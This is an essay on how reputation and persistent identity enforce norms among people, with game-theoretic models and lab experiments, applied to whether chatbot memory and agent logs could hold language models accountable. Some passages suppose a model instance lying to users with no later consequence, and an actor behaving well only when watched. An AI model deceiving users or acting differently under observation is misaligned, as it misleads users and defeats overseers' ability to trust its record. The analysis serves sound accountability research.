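# Reputation, Persistent Identity and Accountability: How They Keep People to Norms, and Whether They Can Do So for Language Models

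## How reputation works, and what a chatbot lacks

Reputation is what a community believes about an actor's past conduct and uses in deciding how to treat that actor. It is one of the ordinary ways people keep one another to norms. Someone who breaks a promise or cheats a customer may never go to court, but other people hear about it and may hold it against him for years. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now give advice, write software and run errands that people used to handle, so many of the same norms apply to what they do. But a model usually starts each conversation with no record of earlier ones, so its past conduct does not put pressure on it in the same way that a person's does. Whether stored memory, lasting identities and logs of conduct could create similar pressure depends first on how reputation works among people.

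Suppose a plumber in a small town charges a customer for a new pump but puts the old one back. She finds out when the heating fails in January, and tells her sister and the man at the hardware shop. By spring, three households that would have called the plumber are calling someone from the next town, though nobody has sued him. If he could foresee this, he had a reason to fit the new pump in the first place.

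Five things have to hold for the story to go this way:

1. People can recognise the plumber again. If he could change his name and his van overnight, the story would attach to nobody.
2. Someone keeps a record of what he did, if only in her head.
3. The record spreads to people who were not there.
4. Those people act on it, which they can do only if there is another plumber to call.
5. The plumber cares what they will do. He needs the work, and he expects to be in town next year.

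People have recorded and shared reputations in many ways. In *Reputation Systems*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues describe how, before the internet, vendors gave references, Better Business Bureaus tallied complaints, and people relied on their own experience and on gossip. Gossip matters more as a group grows, because most people never see the conduct they have to judge. But it can be unreliable, since people lie about their rivals. Subjects did lie about their rivals in a 2021 experiment, *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation*, yet the system still worked tolerably well. The more a subject had cooperated in earlier rounds, the more likely others were to cooperate with that subject. A record can therefore be useful even if parts of it are false, but not if it is entirely made up. The paper concludes that reputation sustains cooperation only where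 the information that spreads is reliable.

### Screening and discipline

The plumber's bad name helped the neighbours, who knew whom to avoid. The prospect of a bad name could also have changed how the plumber behaved. The first effect is screening, the use of a reputation to choose whom to trust, whether or not the record changes anyone's behaviour. The second is discipline, the change in an actor's behaviour that comes from expecting its record to be used later. Researchers on cooperation usually mention the two together. For instance, *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game* (2021) describes reputation as both shaping what people expect of prospective partners and motivating them to give up an immediate gain for the sake of later dealings.

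Either effect can occur without the other. Suppose the plumber retires in June and moves to the coast. In May his record is as informative as it ever was, and a sensible neighbour will consult it, but he has little left to lose by cheating her. Or suppose a plumber new to the town believes, wrongly, that the neighbours compare notes. He fits the new pump, and there is no reputation anywhere in the story. Screening depends on the record, and on the past being a fair guide to the future. Discipline depends on what the actor expects. (How much future business it takes to outweigh a quick profit is a matter for the theory of repeated games.)

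Discipline and screening are hard to tell apart in data. If a town starts publishing complaints and its plumbing gets better, the plumbers may have improved their work, or the bad ones may have lost customers to the good ones without anybody changing. Discipline can also make the evidence used for screening less reliable. A dishonest plumber who behaves well because people are watching builds up the same clean record as an honest one, so the record is a poor guide to what he will do when nobody is watching.

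### How a language model runs

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. The company that trains the model, called the developer, adjusts the weights during training and then fixes them for release. Each released set is a model version. To get a reply, software gives the version a text containing any instructions and the conversation so far. The model computes a likely next fragment, the software adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. None of this changes the weights. The software then clears the text, and the next conversation starts from only the same weights, unless an outside program has saved the text and puts it back. Engineers call such a model stateless.

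The window empties more often than a user would guess. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude, the interface is stateless by default, so the programmer's software has to send the entire conversation again with every request, even for the second reply in a chat. An experimental option lets Anthropic store the transcript instead, but it expires five minutes after the last request. Programmers may also write the model's earlier replies themselves, so the model's only record of its past conduct can be fabricated.

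An instance is one running use of a version, with its own instructions and its own text. Willison (2024) quotes Jason Clinton of Anthropic as saying that the company ran Claude 3 as a single file, which never changes once loaded, on tens of thousands of identical servers. A great many instances of one version can run at the same time, and by default none of them has access to what the others are doing. When someone says "The chatbot lied to me", "the chatbot" could refer to an instance, a version, or a product name that will outlast both, and each would carry a reputation differently.

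### What the chat products remember

Since 2024, the large chat companies have added software that saves some information from conversations and puts it back into the model's context window later. ChatGPT's memory began in April of that year. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, it was at first a list of notes that the software wrote during a chat, usually because the user had asked it to remember something. A year later, OpenAI added a background process that reviews old chats and writes a description of the user. In June 2026 it rebuilt the feature around that process, starting with paying subscribers in the United States. The description includes details such as the user's camera equipment, a preference for quiet restaurants, and a trip to Singapore, which the process changes from future to past tense once July is over.

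By late 2026, the material can also include uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. OpenAI designs the system to work over several years. A user can read, correct or delete a summary. If the user switches off the use of past chats, OpenAI schedules the information drawn from those chats to be deleted within 30 days.

Anthropic turns Claude's memory on by default for personal plans and leaves it off for company plans until an administrator enables it. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, the software saves notes on the user's job and projects, the people and places in the user's life, and how the user likes things written. It leaves out health, religion and politics unless the user opts in. Deleting a conversation does not delete the notes that came from it, which the user has to remove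 separately. Since the summer of 2026, Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, has also used these notes when it runs in the cloud. Google's Gemini can draw on past chats and connected Google apps. Google deletes the stored activity after 18 months unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no automatic deletion. It keeps conversations for up to 72 hours even for users who have turned saving off.

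Nearly all of this is about the user. Such notes help an assistant serve that user, but they don't record what people think of the assistant. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) describes a tool that Google launched in March 2026 for moving these notes from a rival's assistant into Gemini. In Google's demonstration, the notes arrive as a block of text headed "User Onboarding Memory Log". Since users can take the record from one company's model to another's, it clearly belongs to them.

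Past chats also contain the model's replies, so they record some of its conduct. A user who complained in March about a wrong answer on tax may find in April that the assistant takes the complaint into account. This small private history between two parties has some value, but it sits in one account and the user can erase it. The next user who asks the same version the same tax question gets the same wrong answer. A community would have a memory of the model only if that second user could learn of the first one's complaint.

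### The five conditions, applied to models

The table compares three kinds of system against the plumber's conditions. The third kind, a long-running agent, is a model that software runs repeatedly, with tools and stored files, so that it can pursue a task for days or longer.

| Condition | Plain chatbot | Chatbot with user memory | Long-running agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Others can recognise it | The version, by name; hardly ever the instance | The same, though one user may feel they know "their" assistant | Yes, if it keeps one name that its operator cannot quietly swap |
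| Someone keeps a record | Users, reviewers and the company do | They do, and the software adds notes on the user | Project notes, and logs of actions where the deployer keeps them |
| The record spreads | By word of mouth, reviews and news | The private notes do not spread | Only if the deployer shares the logs |
| Others act on it | They switch products | They switch, and can take their notes along | They could refuse to deal with that agent |
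| It cares what they will do | No experience carries over; any concern has to come from training or from the text in the window | The same, plus whatever the notes contain about past complaints | Unsettled; earlier consequences can at least enter the window |

The plain chatbot does better here than its statelessness might suggest, because people remember what it did. They talk about it, reviewers test it, and newspapers report on it, so a version can get a bad name within a week, which is enough for screening. The chatbot falls short in the last row of the table.

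Whether a model cares about anything is a hard question, but for discipline it is enough that the model acts differently when the text in its context window indicates that others will use the record of what it does. A stateless model cannot learn from its own punishment, as the plumber does when customers stop booking, but it could still respond to the prospect of being judged. Training might have built that response into the weights, and a sentence in the instructions might trigger it.

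In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values Anthropic wants its models to have, Askell and Carlsmith argue that Claude is in "an unusually repeated game" because it talks with so many people, so a lie that looks harmless in one conversation can damage trust in Claude everywhere. This seems right about the name Claude, and Anthropic has customers to lose. It is much less clear that the instance that tells the lie has any later round to face. Its conversation ends, and the user's anger falls on other instances or on Anthropic. On this argument, the model should give weight to a loss that falls on others, as a loyal employee might. Training may well produce that disposition, but an employee can also lose the job, and the instance has no obvious equivalent.

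Companies can also use a model's conduct to train later versions. OpenAI may use chats from personal accounts to improve its models, where the user's settings allow it, so a bad reply today can lead to a better version next year. This is a real consequence, but it is not discipline in the sense used here, because it works by replacing the model with a better-trained one and does not require the model to expect anything.

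Long-running agents come closest to the plumber, and much of the hope for restoring reputation rests on them. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) single out agents that keep their state and remember past dealings. They argue that society could make such an agent "addressable" by giving it a stable name, through a register or a cryptographic key, so that others can identify and sanction it. They compare it to a ship in maritime law, which a court can seize and sell when the owner is out of reach. The comparison works well for recognition and compensation, but less well for discipline, because the threat of seizure works on shipowners, who take care to avoid losing the vessel. Leibo and colleagues are most concerned with agents that have no owner. The threat would change such an agent's conduct only if the agent's own behaviour responded to it. Otherwise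 seizure would just stop the agent, though that may be reason enough to do it.

Present agents also carry fairly little from one session to the next. DevTools Summary's *Claude Code Now Remembers What It Learns Across Sessions* describes the memory of Anthropic's coding agent. The agent keeps a folder of notes for each project, with an index file whose first 200 lines load into every new session. The notes cover build commands, testing habits and debugging patterns. They would help the agent resume its earlier work, but they don't record which people it let down.

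In one respect, a model version is a better subject for reputation than a plumber. A plumber can reform, start drinking or cut corners as retirement nears, so his record from five years ago may mislead. A version's weights do not change after release. Clinton described the single unchanging file in reply to users who were sure that Claude 3 had got worse since launch, to explain that Anthropic could see no source of drift. If a company runs its model this way, a version's behavior with ten thousand strangers last month is good evidence of how it will behave with the next one under similar instructions. Reputation can therefore work very well for screening, even if the prospect of judgment has never affected a reply and so provides no discipline.

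Clinton's evidence covers only one company and one generation of models. Even within one model, replies vary by chance, and deployers, the businesses that put a model into use, give it different instructions and permissions. User memory adds more variation, because two people who type the same question no longer send the model the same text. Anthropic has also already retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own platforms, and the model's successors have different weights under much the same name. A customer who trusts the new version because the old one behaved well is relying on the company that trained both.

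## Theory: when a remembered past makes good conduct pay

The plumber will fit the new pump if the business he stands to lose is worth more to him than the pump he could keep. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, have worked out how much future business is enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Their usual model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's decision. Two traders who swap parcels by post are in this position, because each can send good stock or rubbish. The table gives the points a trader earns from one swap.

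| | The other sends good stock | The other sends rubbish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Send good stock | 3 | 0 |
| Send rubbish | 5 | 1 |

A trader earns more by sending rubbish whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other deals honestly and 1 instead of 0 if the other also sends rubbish. Two traders who swap only once will therefore both send rubbish and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by dealing honestly.

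### Repeated dealings and the one-half threshold

Suppose instead that they keep swapping, and that after every swap there is a chance p of another one. Both follow the same plan: send good stock until the other cheats, then send rubbish for ever. A trader who stays honest can expect

3 + 3p + 3p² + … = 3/(1 − p) points.

A trader who cheats now gets 5 points, and then 1 point from each later swap:

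5 + p + p² + … = 5 + p/(1 − p) points.

Honesty does at least as well if 3/(1 − p) ≥ 5 + p/(1 − p). Multiplying both sides by 1 − p gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4p, so p has to be at least one half.

Cheating gains the trader 2 points once and loses him 2 points in each later swap, so he comes out ahead only if he expects fewer than one later swap. When p is one half, he expects exactly one. A harsher punishment would not help, because permanent retaliation already holds him to 1 point per swap, and he can always get at least that by sending rubbish every time.

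The threshold depends on the payoffs. If a trader who loses this partner can find other business worth 2 points a month instead of 1, p has to be at least two thirds. The threshold also rises with impatience. With the original payoffs, if a trader values next month's points at nine tenths of this month's, p has to be at least about 0.56, because p times 0.9 has to reach one half. Together, p and this discount make up the trader's time horizon, meaning how much future interaction he expects and how heavily he weighs it.

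This is one case of what game theorists call the folk theorem. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved a general version in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. If players are patient enough, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium, provided that each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on him. An equilibrium is a set of plans in which no player can do better by changing only his own. Much of the difficulty lies in making the punishments believable, because the players who are supposed to punish need a reason to do it. This is easy for the two traders, because once each expects rubbish from the other, sending rubbish is his best reply.

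Sending rubbish every month from the start is also an equilibrium, however high p is. A long future makes honesty possible but doesn't guarantee it, and the theorem gives no way to predict which equilibrium a given pair of traders will reach.

### A known last round

Now suppose the traders know that they will swap exactly ten times. Neither can punish the other after the tenth swap, so both send rubbish in it. Both can foresee this during the ninth, and nothing they do then will change the tenth, so they have no reason to send good stock in the ninth either. The same goes for the eighth, and so on back to the first. This reasoning, called backward induction, applies equally to a thousand swaps if both traders know which one is the last. With p at one half, by contrast, the traders can expect only two swaps in all but can still stay honest, because they never reach a swap that they know to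 be the last.

Cooperation also dies out, though more slowly, among players who do no reasoning and just copy whatever has been earning most. Nachbar (1989) simulated such players in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* and found that partial cooperation could flourish for long stretches before cooperation eventually disappeared. Nachbar also traced the success of cooperation in Robert Axelrod's better-known simulation to limits on the strategies available to players, which had changed the game's equilibria.

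Backward induction requires both traders to be sure which round is the last, sure that the other is sure, and so on. According to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, even a very small departure from this shared certainty makes cooperation possible again.

In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) kept the number of rounds certain but introduced doubt about the other player. One trader, say Carl, thinks the other, Ruth, is almost certainly out for her own gain, and she is. But he allows a small chance, t, that she can only play tit-for-tat, starting honestly and then copying his previous move.

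If Ruth ever does something that a tit-for-tat player would not do, Carl knows she is not one. Backward induction then applies, and both earn 1 point per swap until the end.

Until that happens, Carl can try sending good stock and switching permanently to rubbish the first time Ruth cheats him. If she does play tit-for-tat, he earns 3 points a swap instead of the 1 he would get from mutual cheating. If she does not, he ends up at most 1 point worse off than under mutual cheating, because of the swap where she first cheats him. With n swaps left, the plan therefore beats mutual cheating by at least 2tn − 1 points on average. Even if t is only one in a hundred, this minimum is 3 points with 200 swaps left, and it grows with n.

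Ruth can work this out too. If she acts like a tit-for-tat player, she never ends up more than 5 points behind Carl, so she shares in these gains. If she cheats, she gets one good swap and loses the rest. She will keep acting like a tit-for-tat player until too few swaps are left to make it worthwhile.

Kreps and colleagues calculated a limit on how early Ruth might stop playing tit-for-tat. With the points used here, the limit is 2 + 6/t swaps from the end, which is 62 if t is one in ten and 602 if t is one in a hundred. The limit does not depend on the length of the game. In a game of 10,000 swaps with t at one in a hundred, Ruth behaves exactly like a tit-for-tat player for at least the first 9,398. She may well continue for longer, because the limit is loose. In a case that Kreps and colleagues checked, their formula allows defection in the last ten rounds, although it should occur only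 in the very last.

In this model, Ruth's reputation is the probability that Carl assigns to her being a tit-for-tat player. As long as protecting that reputation gives her enough reason to cooperate, her cooperation doesn't help Carl tell whether she is one, just as a clean record doesn't show that a plumber is honest if he knows that people are watching.

Kreps and colleagues show that much the same happens even if Carl knows exactly what Ruth is, as long as she is not sure that he knows. She keeps up the act in the hope of fooling him, and he pretends to be fooled because he profits from it.

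The weak point of the 1982 model is its choice of tit-for-tat. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that the possibility of a suitably chosen odd player, however unlikely, can support any outcome the folk theorem allows. The model therefore explains cooperation only if people suspect one another of something like tit-for-tat, and not of some other quirk. Kreps and colleagues also tried a milder suspicion, that the other player might simply enjoy mutual cooperation. Cooperation is then possible only if both players have this suspicion, and even then it is not the only equilibrium. Whether people have the right suspicions has to be tested by experiment. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller found that the tit-for-tat version predicted laboratory play fairly well.

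### Strangers and shared records

Ruth and Carl deal with each other again and again, so each needs to remember only how the other has behaved. The plumber's neighbours had to judge him by what he had done to somebody else. Biologists call it indirect reciprocity when people help those who are known to have helped others. According to *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, it depends on a group's collective memory.

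The standard model is the donation game. Two strangers meet once, and one of them, the donor, can pay a cost c to give the other a larger benefit b. A donor who thinks only of this meeting keeps the money, and if everyone does so, nobody gets help.

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, found a simple condition for escaping this. The chance of knowing a partner's record, q, must exceed c/b. To see why, take a population in which almost everyone is a discriminator, who helps unless he knows that the recipient has a bad record. Count one turn as donor and one as recipient:

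- A discriminator gives help and gets it, and so earns b − c.
- A defector never gives. He still gets help from anyone who does not know his record, which happens with chance 1 − q, and so earns (1 − q)b.

The discriminator does better if b − c > (1 − q)b, which simplifies to q > c/b. If help costs 1 and is worth 3, the record has to reach a partner more than one time in three. At exactly one in three, both earn 2. If the record reaches a partner half the time, the defector earns only 1.5 and discriminators keep their advantage. If it reaches a partner a quarter of the time, the defector earns 2.25 and cheating spreads.

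The record therefore doesn't have to reach everyone. Patchy gossip is enough when help takes little from the giver and is valuable to the receiver. But this calculation assumes a population that already cooperates. Good records can protect that cooperation but may not be enough to start it. With q at one half, a lone discriminator among defectors loses half a point on average by helping people whose records he doesn't know, while the defectors lose nothing.

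Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, analyse a donation game in which players alternate between giving and receiving, with a new partner each time. They prove that self-interested players can sustain cooperation if everyone can see everyone's record, the game has no end, and players value the next round at least c/b times as much as the present one. A donor gives up c now to keep a good name, which brings b in the next round. With the same b and c as before, the next round must count for at least one third as much as the present one.

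Now suppose that records are also incomplete and that a bad record is permanent. Good conduct then pays only if the weight a player gives the next round, multiplied by the chance that his record gets through, is at least c/b. If he weighs the next round at 0.6 and his record gets through half the time, the product is 0.3, just short of the required one third, so he will cheat even though each number is high enough by itself.

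Zhu and colleagues also prove that everyone defects if only the two people who meet can see what happened. They prove that if the game has a known last round, everyone defects from the start, however complete the public record is, because backward induction works among strangers just as it does between Ruth and Carl.

### Which refusals count against a person

Nowak and Sigmund's players each have an image score, which rises when they help and falls when they refuse. Suppose Dan has never helped anybody. Anna knows this and rightly refuses to help him, which lowers her own score. Clara, who meets Anna next, sees the lower score and refuses to help her. Anna could have protected her score by helping Dan, but then Dan would have received help despite his record. Roberts (2015), in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, calls this the "Achilles heel" of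 image scoring and notes that cooperation in such models comes and goes in cycles. The derivation of q > c/b hides the problem because it assumes there are almost no defectors, so players rarely have to refuse anyone.

The economist Robert Sugden had already described a rule that avoids this problem. Milinski (2016) explains in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* that under this "standing" rule, everybody starts in good standing and loses it only by failing to help someone who is also in good standing, so Anna can refuse Dan and keep her good name. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, describe a stricter rule, under which refusing a bad person earns a good reputation and helping one earns a bad reputation. This norm emerged when they simulated groups with different norms under mutation and selection.

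| What the donor does | Image scoring | Standing | Stern judging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helps a good person | Score rises | No harm | Good |
| Refuses a good person | Score falls | Loses good standing | Bad |
| Helps a bad person | Score rises | No harm | Bad |
| Refuses a bad person | Score falls | No harm | Good |

Many other rules are possible, but most fail. Takács, Gross and colleagues (2021) report in *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* that theorists have found only eight norms that sustain cooperation when observers make mistakes and new strategies keep appearing. Under all eight, a good person who helps another good person stays good, and anyone who refuses to help a good person becomes bad. A good person can refuse to help a bad one and stay good, and a bad person can become good again by helping a good one. Stern judging meets all these conditions, but image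 scoring fails the one about refusing bad people because it treats Anna's refusal and Dan's as the same act.

The better rules need a more detailed record. Clara can apply image scoring if she knows only that Anna refused someone, but to apply standing or stern judging she also has to know whom Anna refused and what that person's reputation was at the time. If Clara never heard about Dan, she will mistake a fair refusal for a selfish one. She and her neighbours also have to judge by the same rule. Standard models assume this, according to *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, although experiments have found that people's norms vary. A bare count of good and bad acts, which a website can easily display, leaves out the details that these rules depend on.

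### Names that cost nothing to change

In all of these models, a bad record stays with the person who earned it, but on the internet people can often drop one name and take another. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, describe a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. When the members found out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse. That group banished her, and she joined another, where she said she was dying of AIDS.

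In their model, members of a large community meet at random each period and play a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn 0. A defector who meets a cooperator earns 2, and the cooperator loses 1. Each period a fraction α of the members leaves and the same number of new people arrive. Everyone can look up the full history of any name.

When members cannot change their names, they can deter cheating by cooperating with everyone except those who cheated in the previous period. This fails if members can easily change names, because a cheat can return under a new one and be welcomed as a newcomer. The community could in principle deter cheating by threatening to end all cooperation after a single offence by anybody, but then one mistake or one vandal would end cooperation for everyone, and in a large community somebody will make a mistake in nearly every period.

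The arrangement that survives is for newcomers to pay dues. An established member who meets a newcomer sometimes defects, and the newcomer has to cooperate anyway. When turnover is low, members need to defect only about half the time. Each defection leaves the newcomer 2 points worse off, since he loses 1 instead of earning 1, so the dues average about 1 point. An established member would gain the same amount by cheating a cooperator once, but he would then have to pay dues again under a new name, so he gains nothing overall by cheating.

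Dues reduce what the community earns. The average payoff per period is close to 1 with fixed names and about 1 − α/(2 − α) with free names, where α is the share of members who leave each period. That is 0.95 if a tenth leave and 0.89 if a fifth leave. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does noticeably better when the community is large and people occasionally make mistakes. Under any arrangement, established members must be enough better off than newcomers that nobody wants to start again under a new name. Letting members take from newcomers creates that gap with the least loss, because the members gain something. Trusting newcomers until they do something wrong would be kinder, but it would leave nobody with a reason to keep a name.

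Newcomers' dues take various forms. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear but sent goods to established buyers immediately. Among people who traded Magic playing cards online, a trader without a record had to send his card first and trust the other to send one in return.

An entry fee for each name would make the dues explicit, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats would also keep out poor, honest people. Friedman and Resnick prefer a name that each person can get only once in each community. An intermediary would check who is applying and then certify a name without seeing it. They compare this to signing the outside of a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto the letter inside. The holder stays anonymous but cannot come back with a second certified name, so the community can trust newcomers again. *Verified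 pseudonymity as governance technology* (Makridis, 2026) takes up a similar idea for today's online communities, where users can still easily abandon a damaged reputation and leave others to bear the consequences.

Even people who cannot change their names have a reason to cheat just before leaving a community if they can plan their exit, because they will no longer need a good reputation there. Friedman and Resnick acknowledge this problem, although members of the community in their own model never know when they will leave. They point to a model by Steven Tadelis in which owners can privately sell their names when they leave, which gives them a reason to protect those names until then.

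### An actor with a future to lose

These results assume that the actor weighs its own future payoffs. A trader who gives no weight to later swaps will cheat whatever p is, and someone who does not mind the dues imposed on newcomers will change names whenever it suits him. The evolutionary models do not require foresight, but the payoff must still return to the strategy that earned it. In Nowak and Sigmund's model, the players calculate nothing, and cooperation spreads because strategies that earn more leave more copies of themselves.

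A language model may not meet this premise, since an instance that lies to a user may never face a later round. In their experiments with language-model agents, Zhu and colleagues supplied the self-interest by instructing each agent to pursue its own long-term gain. Even then, models built for reasoning followed the incentives more closely than chat models, which often cooperated when doing so did not benefit them. The mathematics covers actors that weigh their own future payoffs, and only experiments can show whether a given language model does this.

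## Laboratory experiments with people: visible records, gossip and last rounds

Experimenters test these theories by paying people to play games like the traders' swap. They change one feature at a time, such as who sees the record, what others can do about it, or whether the players know when the game will end, so that they can attribute a difference in how people behave to that change.

### Giving to those who gave

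In *Cooperation through image scoring in humans*, Wedekind and Milinski (2000) ran the donation game with 79 players, in groups of about ten, over six rounds. Donors could see how generous a recipient had been to others, and nobody could repay a favour directly. On average, recipients who got money had been more generous than those who got none.

The result has held up well. *Cooperation through Image Scoring* (2020), a replication with 60 people in London, lists nine earlier experiments that confirmed it, five of them by members of the original team. Players could give up 50 pence to give an anonymous partner £2. Each gift raised the donor's image score by one point, and each refusal lowered it by one. Recipients who got the money scored about 0.9 points above the average for their group and round, and those who were refused scored about 0.5 below it. Still, many donors refused a generous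 partner or gave to a selfish one.

So people do use records for screening. These games are not evidence of discipline, since players may give without thinking about their scores. Players also had no financial reason to build a good score, because generosity was unprofitable in both experiments. In London the people who gave least earned the most, possibly because twelve rounds were too few for a good reputation to bring in much.

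It is also unclear which rule donors apply. Under the standing rule, donors should excuse someone who refused to help a selfish person. Two early experiments tested whether they do, and only one found evidence of it.

### When nobody will use the record again

To test whether a record disciplines people, an experimenter has to keep the record the same and change only what people expect to happen to it. Milinski, Semmann and Krambeck (2002) did this in *Reputation helps solve the ‘tragedy of the commons’* with 114 first-year students in Hamburg. The students played in 19 groups of six, and each student kept the same made-up name for the whole session.

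The students played two kinds of round. In a public goods round, each student could put 2.50 marks into a pool, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally among all six. A contributor got back only a third of what he put in, so he always earned more by keeping his money, although everyone gained if everyone contributed. In a helping round, a student could give up 2.50 marks so that another received 4. Everyone could see how the student who might receive the money had behaved in both kinds of round.

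Ten groups alternated between public goods rounds and helping rounds, and their contributions to the pool held steady. The other nine groups played eight public goods rounds in a row before any helping rounds, and their contributions fell. In the alternating groups, donors were more likely to refuse to help a student who had just contributed nothing to the pool.

All the groups then finished with four public goods rounds. The experimenters told ten groups that there would be no more helping rounds, and didn't tell the other nine. Contributions fell in the groups that knew but held up in the others. Nobody could choose partners in these rounds, so screening cannot explain the difference. The students who knew differed only in that they no longer expected anyone to refuse them help later because of what they did now. This is about the cleanest laboratory demonstration of discipline, although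 it rests on four or five groups in each condition. In a follow-up, *Strategic investment in reputation*, Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski (2004) found that people also played the public goods game differently depending on whether players in the other game would know what they had done.

### Trading with and without feedback

Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004), in *How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?*, built a small version of an online market. A buyer could keep 35 cents or send it to a seller. If the seller shipped, both ended up with 50 cents. If not, the seller ended up with 70 cents and the buyer with none. Buying therefore paid only if the chance of shipping was above 70%.

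The experimenters divided 144 students at Pennsylvania State University equally among three markets. Each market ran for 30 rounds, and everyone knew this in advance. The students took turns buying and selling. The shipping rates below come from a companion paper, *Trust among Internet Traders* (2004). The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Market | What a buyer could see | Buyers who ordered | Orders that sellers shipped | Possible trades completed |
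| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strangers | Nothing about the seller | 37% | 39% | 14% |
| Feedback | The seller's full record with other buyers | 56% | 73% | 41% |
| Partners | The same seller's record in every earlier round | 83% | 87% | 72% |

In the feedback market, buyers ordered 65% of the time from a seller who had shipped his last order, but only 33% of the time from one who had not. They were right to discriminate, because an order earned them 40 cents on average from the first kind of seller and 17 cents from the second, compared with 35 cents for not ordering. Unlike the selfish players in the model of Kreps and colleagues, many of these sellers damaged their records early by not shipping, so the records were informative.

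Some of the rise in shipping from 39% to 73% may therefore come from screening, since buyers sent fewer orders to known cheats. The end of the game gives better evidence of discipline. Every student's last turn as a seller came in round 29 or 30, and in those rounds trade collapsed in both the feedback and the partners markets. Buyers had longer records to consult than in any earlier round, but sellers no longer had future customers to lose. The strangers market had no comparable drop at the end. Its sellers had never had a reputation to protect, and trade there had been dwindling all along.

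The gap between the feedback and partners markets is harder to explain with theory. In standard models, it makes no difference whether the next buyer learned about a seller from experience or from a screen. Bolton and colleagues attribute the gap to effects on other people. Buyers who had been cheated by one seller became less willing to order from any seller, so honest sellers lost business too. Buyers who tried a seller without a record also lost money, earning 31 cents on average instead of 35, while the information mostly helped later buyers. With a fixed partner, the buyer who took that risk could use what he learned.

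### Gossip and the power to exclude

In that market, a computer passed on every record in full, but the plumber's customers had to talk to one another. Feinberg, Willer and Schultz (2014), in *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups*, tested the effect of gossip, first by itself and then when listeners could act on it. The 216 participants played in groups of four. In each round, everyone received ten points, worth 2.5 cents each, and chose how many to put into a pool that the experimenters doubled and shared out equally. The players then moved to new groups, and no two met twice in the same game.

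Everyone played six rounds of each of three versions. In the basic version, players in a new group could not learn how a member had behaved in the previous one. In the gossip version, players could write a note about one member of their group to the people that member would meet next. In the third version, the people who received the notes could also vote to exclude someone from the coming round. Two votes were enough, and the excluded player earned nothing.

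Out of a possible 60 points, players contributed an average of 17.5 in the basic version, 29.8 with gossip, and 42.9 with gossip and exclusion, even counting excluded players' contributions as zero. Players earned nothing for writing a note, but those in the gossip version wrote one 85% of the time they had the chance, and they wrote most about people who had given little.

Part of this was discipline, meaning that players gave more because of what others might later do. The amounts already differed in the first round, before anyone had read a note or cast a vote. In that round, players gave 4.9 points in the basic version, 6.0 with gossip, and 6.8 with both gossip and exclusion.

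After that, contributions fell in the first two versions and rose in the third. With gossip alone, someone who read a bad note could protect himself only by holding back his own points, which also hurt the innocent members of his group. A vote let him act against only the person the note described. Players whom a group had excluded gave about 2.9 points more after their return than they had before, while the others increased their contributions by only 0.3 over the same rounds. Exclusion reduced a group's earnings at first, because three players had fewer points to pool and the experimenters multiplied their pool by 1.5 instead of 2. By the sixth round, however, groups that could exclude people were earning more than groups in the other two versions.

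### Fixed and random endings

Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, tested whether people respond to a game's time horizon as game theory predicts. After each round of a prisoner's dilemma, chance decided whether the pair would play another. A game with a three-in-four chance of continuing lasts four rounds on average, so Dal Bó could compare it with a game of exactly four rounds. For the same expected length, people cooperated more when the ending was random. The prospect of future rounds reduced cheating, and its effect closely matched the theoretical predictions.

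Even a horizon long enough to make cooperation an equilibrium doesn't guarantee it, which is consistent with the folk theorem. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette later had each player take part in between 23 and 77 such games. Cooperation fell to low levels as players gained experience when it could not be an equilibrium, and experienced players often failed to establish it even when it could.

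When a game has a fixed ending, players have to learn when to stop cooperating. In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames* (Selten and Stoecker, 1986), 35 people played 25 games of ten rounds each, changing partners between games. Experienced players typically cooperated until shortly before the end, although backward induction implies defecting from the first round. Over the later games, they moved their planned defection earlier. Such end-game defection breaks a cooperative norm because no later interaction remains in which the defector can be punished.

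Other experiments gave seemingly conflicting results on whether experience destroys cooperation. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018) reanalysed them and ran a new one. They found that people learn to cooperate up to some round and then stop, and that among pairs who get cooperation going, the first defection comes earlier with experience. The total amount of cooperation can hide this, because players may learn to cooperate at the start of a game while also learning to defect sooner at the end.

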